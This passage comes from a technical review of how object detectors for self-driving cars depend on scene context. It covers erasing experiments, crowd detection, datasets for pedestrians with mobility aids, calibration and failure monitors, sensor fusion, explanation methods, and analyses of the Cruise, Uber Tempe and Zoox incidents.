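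These detectors had difficulties in crowds, according to *CrowdQuery* (2025), and researchers began to adapt them. A plausible reason is that two people who overlap heavily produce nearly the same features, so a network that has learned to suppress duplicate boxes for one person may also suppress the other person's box. One adapted design brings back NMS, using it between the network's stages to thin out the queries. *CrowdQuery* instead guides the queries with an estimate of crowd density.

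Removing NMS therefore eliminates one known cause of misses, but the network still has to make the same difficult choice. Misses also become harder to trace. With NMS, an engineer can look up which box caused the missing one to be deleted, but a transformer keeps no such record. A fair comparison would test both kinds of detector on the same street crowds and report recall at each level of overlap.

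### Erasing one object and watching the others

Different kinds of objects also appear together, and networks can learn these pairings. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested for this in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* by erasing one object from a photograph and comparing a network's output before and after. They cut the object out along its true outline and had a separate network fill the hole with plausible background. They tested networks that classify whole images or label every pixel, not detectors that draw boxes around objects.

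For image classification on COCO, they compared the classifier's score for an object when that object was erased with its score when a companion object was erased instead. A photograph with a keyboard but no monitor should get a higher "keyboard" score than the same photograph with a monitor but no keyboard. In one case the classifier gave 1.99 to the photograph with the keyboard and 4.67 to the one without. Across all classes, the score with the object erased was higher than at least one score with a companion erased in 34% of cases, and higher than the average of those scores in 24%.

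For computer mice, the classifier failed the stricter test more than 90% of the time, despite an average precision (AP) of 0.88. Most test photographs of a mouse also show the objects usually found with it, so this weakness barely lowers the AP.

The same thing happened in one photograph of a small, distant person and a clearly visible kite. The classifier scored "person" higher with the person erased than with the kite erased.

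Shetty and colleagues tested pixel labelling with UperNet, a segmentation network, on ADE20K, a collection of varied indoor and outdoor scenes. They counted how often erasing one class changed the IoU of another by more than a set amount. Erasing cars changed the IoU of roads by more than that amount in 21% of images, and that of pavements in 22%. In one example, the network labelled part of the road as pavement after they erased the car. On Cityscapes, Son and colleagues found a dependence in the opposite direction. The detector missed cars when they removed the road's features.

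The measure behind the 21% and 22% counts improvements as well as losses. The filled-in patches could also disturb the network. Shetty and colleagues reply that erasing most other classes had little effect, which would be odd if the patches caused the changes. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a patch that replaces a car lies directly on the road, unlike one that replaces a hanging picture.

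They also compared 258 unedited photographs that contain cars with 149 that don't. The table gives the IoU on roads and pavements for the ordinary network and for one trained partly on photographs with objects erased.

| | Road, with cars | Road, no cars | Pavement, with cars | Pavement, no cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Training with erased objects | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

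The gaps of 0.18 for roads and 0.27 for pavements are much larger than the erasing test would lead one to expect, but they are weaker evidence of context dependence because streets without cars differ from streets with cars in many other ways. They may be narrower, less clearly marked or farther from a town, and a country lane may be hard to label with or without a car on it.

Comparing the two rows avoids that difficulty because both networks labelled the same photographs. Training with erased objects narrowed the gap by 0.04 for roads and 0.06 for pavements. It did this by raising scores on photographs without cars, while scores on photographs with cars did not improve. So roughly a fifth of each gap probably comes from the network relying on cars. The rest could come from reliance that this training failed to remove or from harder scenes.

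### What training on erased objects can fix

The choice of objects to erase made a large difference. When Shetty and colleagues picked them at random, the mean IoU over all classes fell from 0.377 with ordinary training to 0.320, because the software often erased beds, sofas or mountains and left a badly damaged image. The best version mostly erased classes that the network already labelled well, and penalised the network for still predicting the erased object. Its mean IoU was 0.385, slightly above ordinary training.

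After this training, erasing an object affected the segmentation of roads in at most 9% of images and of pavements in at most 14%. But the same network filled in the erased areas in both the training and test images, so the segmentation network may partly have learned to process those filled-in patches.

A classifier that scores better on edited pictures is not necessarily better on real ones. Training with a direct penalty for getting the keyboard-and-monitor kind of ordering wrong cut the failures from 34% to 25%, while training on photographs with random objects erased cut them only to 32%. Yet on 1,071 real photographs of objects in unusual situations, the version trained with erased objects did better, with a mean AP of 0.54, against 0.52 for the version trained with the penalty and 0.50 for ordinary training.

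In a smaller experiment, Shetty and colleagues tested the effect of training data that contain no isolated objects. They trained UperNet to label only cars, roads and pavements, using only images that showed at least two of the three. On images with just one, the model's mean IoU was 0.52, compared with 0.67 after training on all the images. Adding photographs with erased objects raised the score from 0.52 to 0.65.

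Part of the initial fall may come from training on a third fewer images. The results also look unstable, because the network trained with erased objects did better overall on the smaller collection (0.82) than on the full one (0.74).

### Skis without a skier

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, tried to reduce a classifier's dependence on companion objects without losing their benefits. They worked with COCO photographs, where skis appear with a person in 2,209 images and without one in only 29. To find the worst cases, they divided a classifier's average score for an object with a given companion by its average score without that companion. They then tested the 20 most affected classes, so their results describe extreme cases. Their results are mean AP for a ResNet-50 image classifier.

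| Training | With the usual companion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.2 | 24.5 |
| Leaving out images that show both | 28.7 | 28.4 |
| Ten times the weight on images without the companion | 60.8 | 30.4 |
| Feature splitting | 66.0 | 28.8 |

Some of the gap in the first row may come from the metric, because precision tends to fall when fewer test images contain the class, and skis without a person are rare. Comparisons within a column don't have this problem, because every method is tested on the same images.

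Feature splitting divides the network's final features into two halves. When a training photograph shows skis without a person, the software replaces the second half with a constant, so only the first half can learn from that photograph. When a person is present, both halves learn. The first half should therefore represent the skis themselves, while the second can represent the objects that appear with them. For cars, maps of the image regions that each half used showed that the first half relied mainly on the car and the second on the road.

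Feature splitting gained 4.3 points on objects without their companions and lost only 0.2 on the others. Giving rare images ten times the weight gained 5.9 points but lost 5.4. Feature splitting seems the better choice for a self-driving car, since most road users appear with their usual companions. But it leaves most of the original gap, and Singh and colleagues list object detection as future work.

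### A driving detector that relies on companions

Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo take the opposite approach with their attention-based detector, which gained AP on BDD100K but lost some on Cityscapes. They also measured the precision of detections within pairs of objects that appear together, which rose from 0.408 to 0.488 on BDD100K and from 0.386 to 0.389 on Cityscapes. A second measure of their own, which compares the pairings among predicted objects with those in the true labels, barely changed on Cityscapes, from 0.972 to 0.973.

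Neither measure can show whether the detector has become worse at finding objects that appear without their usual neighbours. A lone pedestrian on a motorway forms no pair, so the first measure doesn't include her. The second could stay high even if the detector missed her, because one unusual case hardly changes the overall pattern of pairings.

This detector may perform much worse when an object's usual companion is missing, as Singh and colleagues found with classifiers. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo did not test for this, but Shetty and colleagues' erasing test would suit the detector well. An engineer could erase the cars around a pedestrian one at a time and record whether the detector still finds the pedestrian, with and without the attention modules.

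### Wheelchairs, bicycles and open car doors

A wheelchair is context if the class is "pedestrian", but part of the object if the class is "wheelchair user". Among street datasets, KITTI has one class for cyclists, whereas Cityscapes labels the rider and the bicycle separately. Neither scheme makes clear how to label someone pushing a bicycle on foot, like the woman whom an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

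The shape of the box can also decide whether a detection counts. Suppose a wheelchair user seen from the side measures 130 pixels tall and 110 wide, including the chair. If a dataset applied CityPersons' fixed width of 0.41 times the height, the annotated box would be only 53 pixels wide. A detector that drew its box around both the person and the chair would reach an IoU of at most 0.48, and the evaluation would record a miss.

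According to *PMMA* (2026), a dataset from Polytechnique Montréal, existing datasets mostly use broad categories such as pedestrians and cyclists, and few separately label people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes. Recognition accuracy for these groups is therefore rarely measured. *PMMA* provides over 28,000 labelled images with nine categories of pedestrians with mobility aids.

Without such labels, a benchmark score can hide the fact that a detector misses everyone in a particular group. If 8 of the 1,579 pedestrians in the CityPersons test used wheelchairs, a detector that missed all 8 would lose only half a percentage point of recall. Failures to detect people with pushchairs or people beside open car doors can go unnoticed in the same way, because these groups have no category of their own either. These are ordinary situations. The Santa Monica girl, for example, had just got out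 of a car.

A dedicated dataset does not remove the influence of the surroundings. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026), a study of wheelchair users boarding automated vehicles, warns that classifiers trained on web pictures may memorise the backgrounds. If most training pictures of wheelchairs show ramps and hospital entrances, a detector could learn to associate wheelchairs with those settings and do worse on one in the middle of a road. Photographing the same people in the same places with and without their mobility aids would show how much the aid itself affects recognition.

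### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver struck a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed what the car had perceived, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the analysis. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, combined its timelines into one in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which gives times relative to the moment the robotaxi touched her.

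| Seconds | Event | Cruise system |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The woman is near the junction | Starts tracking her |
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crosswalk | Predicts that she will clear its lane, and speeds up |
| −4.8 | She is in or near the Nissan's lane | Predicts conflicting paths for her and the Nissan, but does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Still classifies her as a pedestrian |
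| −2.0 | The Nissan is carrying her | Loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Does not brake |
| −0.3 | She lies in the lane | Classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | She lies in the lane | Sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Wrongly registers a side collision |
| +1.8 | She is under the car | Stops briefly, then starts to pull over |
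| +8.8 | She is still under the car | Comes to its final stop |

The system tracked the woman without difficulty while she was walking, but lost track of her while she was on the Nissan, first on its bonnet and then on its roof. We cannot tell whether this was context bias, with the unusual sight of a pedestrian on top of a moving car making her harder to recognise, or whether the system would have lost a tumbling person against any background. Her posture and speed changed at the same moment as her surroundings, and the published analysis redacts much of the detail about perception. Lidar also contributed to the tracking, so this is not a test of a camera detector.

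According to Exponent, the dragging resulted from a wrong estimate of the pedestrian's position, not from the missing label. After a collision, the system treats everything that is not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so it did not need to identify what it had hit. The car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of her at close range. From the wrong position, the system inferred a side collision, which called for pulling over, instead of a frontal one, which would have called for staying put.

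A mislabelled lane edge on the map made things worse, because it kept the car from registering that it was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed. One camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the system detected the legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

Exponent and Koopman differ more on the first impact. Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have failed too. The first claim is hard to accept, because Exponent also calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision, and that deadline came 2.1 seconds after the Nissan struck her. That is plenty of time for a computer but little for a person, since Exponent assumes people take 2 to 3 seconds to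 react to an unexpected hazard at night.

Koopman argues that the car should not have "forgotten" a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away. The car had tracked her for more than half a minute, and its camera had recorded the impact. Those earlier frames made it very likely that an unidentified object landing in its lane was a person. They were also a reason to wait for the remote staff after the car stopped, but it began to move again about a twentieth of a second later.

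## Ambiguous scenes, where expectation decides

Image evidence is ambiguous when it fits more than one class about equally well. A dark upright shape 25 pixels tall could be a pedestrian, a litter bin or a tree trunk, and no detector can recover detail that the camera did not record. Human annotators have the same trouble, and *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) traces their disagreements to distant pedestrians, poor light and crowds in which people hide one another. Annotators see the whole street when they decide, so their labels for such figures probably reflect some of their expectations, which a detector then learns.

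Other images are ambiguous even though every detail is sharp. A life-size person in an advertisement on the side of a bus has the face, clothes and legs of a pedestrian, and so does a reflection in a shop window. The surroundings show that the figure isn't a pedestrian, because it stops at the edge of a panel and its feet don't touch the road. A detector that ignored context would mistake the advertisement for a pedestrian every time the bus went past.

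### One figure in two places

Suppose the pixels of a dim figure are 100 times as likely if it is a pedestrian as if it is something else. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the final odds that the figure is a pedestrian are then 100 times the odds based on the surroundings alone.

| Place | Odds from the surroundings | Final odds | Probability of a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 1 to 20 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
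| Open road | 1 to 2,000 | 1 to 20 | 5% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports her at the crossing but not on the open road. The evidence from her appearance would have to be twenty times stronger for the detector to report her on the open road. These numbers are invented, and a network might not do this multiplication exactly.

As with the half-hidden pedestrian on the motorway, even a low probability can justify caution. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, braking is worthwhile whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above about 0.1%. But at 5% the car would brake for nothing 19 times for every real pedestrian, so it may be better to ease off the accelerator until the car can see more clearly what is there. The planner can do neither if the detector has already discarded the box for scoring below the threshold.

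### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber Advanced Technologies Group test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. It was then travelling at 44 mph, and it hit her at 39 mph.

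| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later classes) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
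| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The recognition stage detected an object early but never classified it consistently, and "pedestrian" is not among the listed classes. A woman walking beside a bicycle fits several classes, and the traffic lane may have made a "vehicle" classification more likely, but nothing published shows how much the surroundings influenced the result.

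The NTSB gives the missing crosswalk as a reason why the system never classified her as a pedestrian, but the missing crosswalk better explains why the system predicted the wrong path for her. The agency also says that the software could predict a path across the road for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. So it must have been able to recognise pedestrians in such places.

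The rest of the failure came from rules in the surrounding software:

- Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. A woman who had been walking steadily across the road became, several times over, a new object that was standing still.
- The class determined where the software expected the object to go. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was.
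- A pedestrian had a presumed goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software had to work out her path from her movement, which required the stable class that she never had.

These rules had much the same effect as a very low prior for people in the road, although they are not context bias in a network, because engineers chose them. They also conflicted with Uber's experience. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed away from junctions.

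The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding a collision would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, so the software waited one second as a precaution against false alarms, then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. Uber was relying on the human operator to intervene, but she had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor management of safety risks as one of the contributing factors.

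Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history when its class changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new software would have classified the woman correctly from about 88 metres and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. At 45 mph, a car braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop, so it would have stopped well short of her. It is unclear from this test how much the tracking history alone would have helped, because the new version contained many other changes. Uber had also had six months to study this crash.

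Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they don't show whether the Volvo would have recognised her in the dark. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided better evidence by recreating the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

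### The Zoox smoke recall

Smoke is ambiguous because it has no fixed outline and can look like fog or exhaust. It can also hide whatever is behind it. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox states that the car braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from remote staff. The scene had no traffic cones, a common sign of a closed road. First responders put cones across two of the three lanes afterwards. Zoox identified no injuries.

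Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its cars because it "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which covers both recognition and behaviour. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) mentions only recognition, but the filing leaves the cause blank and does not establish that recognition was the whole problem. The software already had some ability to detect smoke, which the update "enhances", and the car reacted to something, but too late. It could have recognised the smoke late, or recognised it in time and treated it as something to drive through.

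As an interim remedy, Zoox strengthened the measures that kept its cars away from active fires, which did not change what the cars recognise. It released the software update on 15 July, two days before Reuters reported the recall, and found no similar event in its records. The case shows that a perception system needs a safe response to scenes in which it cannot identify what is ahead, but it does not show context bias.

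### When a score of 70% means 70%

A car could respond more cautiously to ambiguous scenes if its detector reported reliably how unsure it was. Confidence scores are *calibrated* if they match the share of predictions that turn out to be correct, so that 70 of every 100 boxes scored at 70% contain what the detector claims. To measure how far a detector falls short, researchers sort its predictions into groups with similar scores and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

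ECE = Σ share of predictions in the group × |average score − share correct|

A well-calibrated detector can still depend on context. If 5 of every 100 dim figures on open roads are people, giving all 100 a 5% score for "person" is perfectly calibrated, even though five of them are people. Good calibration on average can also hide poor calibration in unusual surroundings. Suppose 1,000 boxes each have a score of 70%, and 72% of the 900 in ordinary surroundings are correct, but only 52% of the 100 in unusual surroundings are. Overall, exactly 70% are correct, so the ECE for this group is zero.

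Engineers often correct a trained detector's confidence scores with a formula fitted to a separate set of images. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which studies 3D object detectors, reports that such corrections fail when conditions differ from those used to fit them. It proposes adjusting the correction for each new object according to how densely the familiar data cover that object's features. This is a sensible way to lower confidence in unfamiliar objects, but it applies only to objects the detector has already proposed.

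Many context errors leave no detected object to adjust. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that unusual backgrounds mostly reduced the number of objects with any detection candidate, and without a candidate there is no score whose uncertainty can be measured. This also limits methods that start from a detection. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a method that alters an object's appearance and measures how much the detector's output varies. In a night-time crosswalk scene recorded by a real automated vehicle, the method filtered out false positives and kept the correct detections. But a test for context errors has to keep the object fixed and vary its surroundings.

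Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, tried to supply the missing number: the probability that a stretch of road without any boxes is really empty. Their network estimates how many object centres to expect in any region of the image, and converts this into a probability:

P(region is empty) = exp(−expected number of object centres)

An expected number of 0.05 gives a 95% probability that the region is empty. The researchers compared this method with ordinary segmentation networks, multiplying the networks' "road" probabilities over all pixels in a region. Multiplying gives strange results, since a region of 1,000 pixels, each 99.9% likely to be road, gets a probability of only 37%. On random regions of that size in Cityscapes, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.06 and 0.22 for three segmentation networks, and between 0.002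 and 0.003 for the new method using the same three network designs.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. Each 1,000-pixel region covers about one two-thousandth of a Cityscapes image, so very few regions contain the centre of an object. A model that gave every region the average probability of containing one would also have an ECE near zero, but would be useless for finding a pedestrian.

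For Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.9915, where 1 is the worst possible value. Almost all the regions were empty, so an error this large means the calculation gave nearly every region almost no chance of being empty. These detectors' scores therefore cannot be combined in this way, but the error is not evidence that the detectors are too confident that the road is clear, which is the danger Riedlinger and colleagues set out to address.

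Their method still fills a gap, though it is less accurate than Faster R-CNN (49% to 55% mAP, against 59%). But it learns where objects are likely to be from the same streets as any other detector, so it may assign a high probability to a stretch of motorway being empty when somebody is walking there.

### Warning of a miss that leaves no trace

A separate monitor can try to predict whether a detector has missed someone in an image, without locating the person. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested this with YOLOv8 on 2,693 COCO photographs of people. They labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it, then checked how well several monitors could tell safe photographs from unsafe ones.

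Three of the monitors raise an alarm when the detector's internal features differ from those in familiar, safe images. Given one safe and one unsafe photograph, they ranked the unsafe one as riskier only 52.5% to 54.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the misses evidently happened in photographs that these monitors did not rate as unusual.

The researchers' own monitor ranked the pair correctly 92.9% of the time. It compares YOLOv8's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabeled images. Small networks convert each set of features into a list of 64 numbers, and training makes the two lists similar for safe images and dissimilar for unsafe ones. When the monitor discarded the images it classified as unsafe, with false alarms limited to 5%, the detector's recall was 84.5% on the remaining images, compared with 64.3% on the full set.

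The monitor improved recall by setting difficult images aside, not by helping the detector find more people. A car still has to get through the difficult street, if only by slowing down. The monitor also had an advantage over the novelty detectors because it trained on examples of missed people. A simpler monitor with the same labels but only DINO's features reached 69.1%, so combining the two networks did help.

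The results were weaker on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised recall from 66.1% to 71.4%. Average recall across weather and five kinds of artwork, such as cartoons and sketches, rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both familiar and novel images, which contradicts its results.

Zimmermann and colleagues did not separate misses caused by context from those caused by small size or occlusion. Running their monitor on ContextShift's edited photographs would separate them. If changing only the background made the detector miss a person and the alarm rise, the monitor would be responding to a context error. However, DINO summarises the whole image and could also depend on the background.

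Some systems run a second check when their uncertainty is high. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) applies commonsense reasoning to traffic lights and to animals in the road, but only when the network's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The check can catch mistakes made with high uncertainty, but it doesn't run if the network classifies the road as empty with high confidence.

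### Lidar, radar, video and maps

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns single camera images, which is a serious objection because a real car has other measurements that can settle some ambiguities. Lidar shows that the person in the bus advertisement is part of a flat surface, and it works in the dark because it provides its own light. The map can identify a dark upright shape as a known post, and video shows whether the shape is walking.

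Simply driving closer helps. With the Caltech camera described earlier, a person 25 pixels tall is about 72 metres away, and at 36 metres she is 50 pixels tall. At 55 km/h the car covers those 36 metres in 2.4 seconds, half the time it would take to reach her.

A second sensor can also outweigh a low expectation. Suppose the lidar returns from the dim figure on the open road also favour a pedestrian by 100 to 1, and the two sensors make independent errors. The combined evidence is then 10,000 to 1, which turns odds of 1 to 2,000 into 5 to 1. The probability that the figure is a pedestrian rises from 5% to 83%, the same as with the camera alone at the crossing.

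This works only if the software combines the evidence correctly. A trained network's score already includes the expectations it learned from its training streets. If both networks give odds of 1 to 20 for a pedestrian and the software multiplies them, the result is 1 to 400, or about 0.25%. The second sensor supplied strong evidence of a person, yet adding its score lowered the estimated probability of one, because the software counted the rarity of pedestrians on open roads twice. Multiplying scores from successive video frames has the same flaw, and the errors in those frames are even less independent than the errors of two sensors.

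A lidar's distance measurements don't depend on what streets usually look like, but the network that interprets them learns from labelled street scenes, much as a camera detector does. The network often has few reflections to interpret. If a lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart in both directions, they are 56 centimetres apart at 80 metres, and a standing person reflects about three of them. Three reflections could come from a post as easily as from a pedestrian, so the network may again rely on the surroundings to tell which it is.

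*TRIM* (2026) describes how lidar detectors miss road users when returns are sparse, the weather is bad or objects hide one another. These misses are silent too, because the planner receives no sign of them. *TRIM* tries to predict them from statistics of the detector's internal activity over several frames. On nuScenes, a driving dataset, this worked better than an otherwise matched monitor that used one frame. The result supports monitoring a detector over several frames, but it does not show how often lidar finds a pedestrian whom a camera missed. A direct test would place the same person in usual and unusual surroundings, record her with both sensors, and count the misses the two detectors share.

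Maps have a similar weakness. Uber's map of Tempe contained kerbs, road markings, signs and buildings, which help distinguish permanent objects from new ones. But a map can show only where people are supposed to cross, not where they will be, and a planner that relies on those crossing places will be least prepared for someone who crosses elsewhere.

Disagreement between sensors may be more useful than an average of their scores. *LFA* (2026) lists it among the existing ways to detect failures, and warns that confidence scores are often too poorly calibrated for the purpose. If lidar registers something solid in the lane and the camera detector returns no box, the car can slow down before its software identifies the object. This would catch a context error in the camera detector, as long as the comparison uses the lidar's raw distances and does not wait for a lidar network to recognise a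 pedestrian. In Tempe, lidar first registered the woman 5.2 seconds before impact, but until 1.5 seconds before impact the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's way.

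## Finding context dependence inside the model

Replacing the background or erasing a car can show that a network depends on context, but each test covers only the change that someone chose to make. Researchers have therefore tried to trace the dependence inside the network. They look for the parts of a scene that raised a score and for the *concepts* involved, which are features, such as a wheel or a kerb, that a unit or direction in the network responds to. Most of this work covers everyday photographs or segmentation networks. Studies of driving models are recent and mostly examine networks that plan a path, not detectors that draw boxes around objects.

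### Why a heatmap mostly redraws the box

The usual tool is a heatmap that colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the network's output. If the network classifies whole photographs, the heatmap can reveal an obvious mistake, such as reliance on a watermark.

Heatmaps are less useful for detectors and segmentation networks. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues note in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) that these heatmaps typically resemble the predicted box or outline. To explain why a segmentation network labelled an area "bus", the software in effect makes one heatmap for every pixel with that label and adds them up. Each pixel's label usually depends most on nearby pixels, so the sum covers the bus. A detector's score for a box also draws mainly on features from inside that box.

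A heatmap also shows only where the network found evidence, not what the evidence was. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' examples, the heatmap for a sheep marked its head and the middle of its body. Their method showed that the detector had responded to bright fur and to a face with ears sticking out on both sides. Heat around a pedestrian's feet could come from her shoes or from context, such as the kerb or her shadow, and the heatmap alone can't show which.

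### Grid saliency: the least context that keeps the prediction

Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, approached the problem by removing the context and restoring as little of it as possible. The software keeps the object's own pixels and paints everything else a single colour. It then searches for the smallest part of the original surroundings that brings the network's score for the object back to its old level. The search minimises

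cost = λ × size of the restored area + average shortfall in score over the object

where λ sets the price of restoring context. A score above the original level counts as no shortfall.

Suppose a segmentation network gives a pedestrian's pixels an average score of 0.9 for "person", which falls to 0.5 when the street is blank. With λ = 0.01 per restored cell of the mask, leaving the street blank gives a loss of 0.4. Restoring ten cells of pavement raises the score to 0.85 and lowers the loss to 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Restoring another twenty cells of wall returns the score to 0.9 but raises the loss to 0.30. The search therefore restores the pavement and leaves the wall blank.

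Hoyer and colleagues first tested grid saliency on images with a known bias. They placed handwritten digits on backgrounds with different textures in the top and bottom halves, and paired one digit with a particular texture during training. The networks did worse on that digit when the pairing no longer held, so they had learned the bias. Grid saliency placed over 90% of the important context in the correct half of the image. Three gradient-based heatmap methods, which estimate how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, placed about 50% there, no better than chance.

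The researchers then applied the method to a DeepLabv3+ segmentation network, using 500 Cityscapes images. The table shows how the important context was divided among some of the scene's classes.

| True class | Network's label | Bicycle | Road | Building | Pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 17% | 11% | 10% |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 13% | 24% | 5% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 12% | 22% | 13% |
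| Person | Rider | 18% | 9% | 13% | 7% |
| Bicycle | Bicycle | 6% | 18% | 15% | 19% |

The bicycle mattered most for recognising riders, although road, vegetation and buildings take up much of the area around them. This dependence on context is hardly a bias, since a person counts as a rider because of what they are riding. Hoyer and colleagues also report that recognising bicycles depended more on the pavement than on the road. The difference is only one percentage point in the table, which covers correctly labelled areas of at least 625 pixels, so it is weak evidence of a preference.

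When the network mislabelled a pedestrian as a rider, bicycles made up 18% of the important context, compared with 3% for correctly labelled pedestrians. In one image, it labelled the head, shoulders and arms of someone with a pushchair as "rider" and the rest of the body as "person". The important context for the mislabelled part included the pushchair's handles, which look somewhat like bicycle handlebars.

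These figures don't prove that bicycles cause the mistake. Pedestrians whom the network takes for riders may simply stand near bicycles more often, in which case any method would find more bicycle pixels around them. Erasing the bicycle and checking whether the label changes back to "person" would show whether the bicycle causes the mistake. Hoyer and colleagues did this kind of test on a COCO photograph of a cow on a road. The network labelled the cow as a horse, but corrected the label once they removed the surroundings.

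The Cityscapes analysis also favours large objects. The main statistics include only objects of at least 10,000 pixels, so a person with CityPersons' proportions must be at least 156 pixels tall to be included. Context probably matters more for smaller pedestrians, but the mask is too coarse to study them well. It has 32 by 16 cells, so each cell covers 64 by 64 pixels of a full Cityscapes image, an area larger than many pedestrians.

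Another limitation is that the search looks only for context that supports a prediction. If a motorway background lowers a pedestrian's score, nothing leads the software to restore that background. To investigate why the network missed a pedestrian, an engineer would have to run the search on the label it wrongly gave to the pedestrian's pixels, such as "road", and find the context that supports that label.

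### L-CRP: tracing one detection through single concepts

Dreyer and colleagues' method, L-CRP, identifies the concepts behind a detection as well as their place in the image. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of one box and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit's share is called its *relevance*. If unit *j* has relevance Rⱼ, a unit *i* in the layer below receives

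Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ ÷ zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*, and zⱼ is the total from all units below. If unit *j* has a relevance of 4 and received contributions of 6 and 2, the two lower units get relevances of 3 and 1.

The method then works in four steps:

1. The software selects one box and traces its class score back to a chosen layer.
2. It adds up the relevance of each channel in that layer. A channel is one of the grids of numbers that make up the feature map, and L-CRP treats each channel as one concept.
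3. It deletes the relevance of all channels but one and traces the rest back to the pixels, which gives a heatmap for that concept alone.
4. It collects the images in which the channel had the most relevance, and a person looks at them to decide what the concept is.

A channel's relevance to a detection differs from how active it is. A channel for spotted skin is active on every giraffe in a photograph, but only some of that activity helps the network detect a particular giraffe. When Dreyer and colleagues switched off the most relevant channels in four networks, the class scores fell faster than when they switched off the most active ones.

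Each concept's heatmap also gives a *context score*, the share of positive relevance that lies outside the object:

context score = positive relevance outside the object ÷ all positive relevance

If a concept has 30 units of relevance inside a pedestrian's box and 20 outside, its context score is 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. The published score is an average over several images. It has to be calculated separately for each class, because a concept can be part of one object and context for another. For example, one channel in YOLOv6 responded to a wavy texture that appeared in blankets on beds, in the feathers of birds and in the water around boats.

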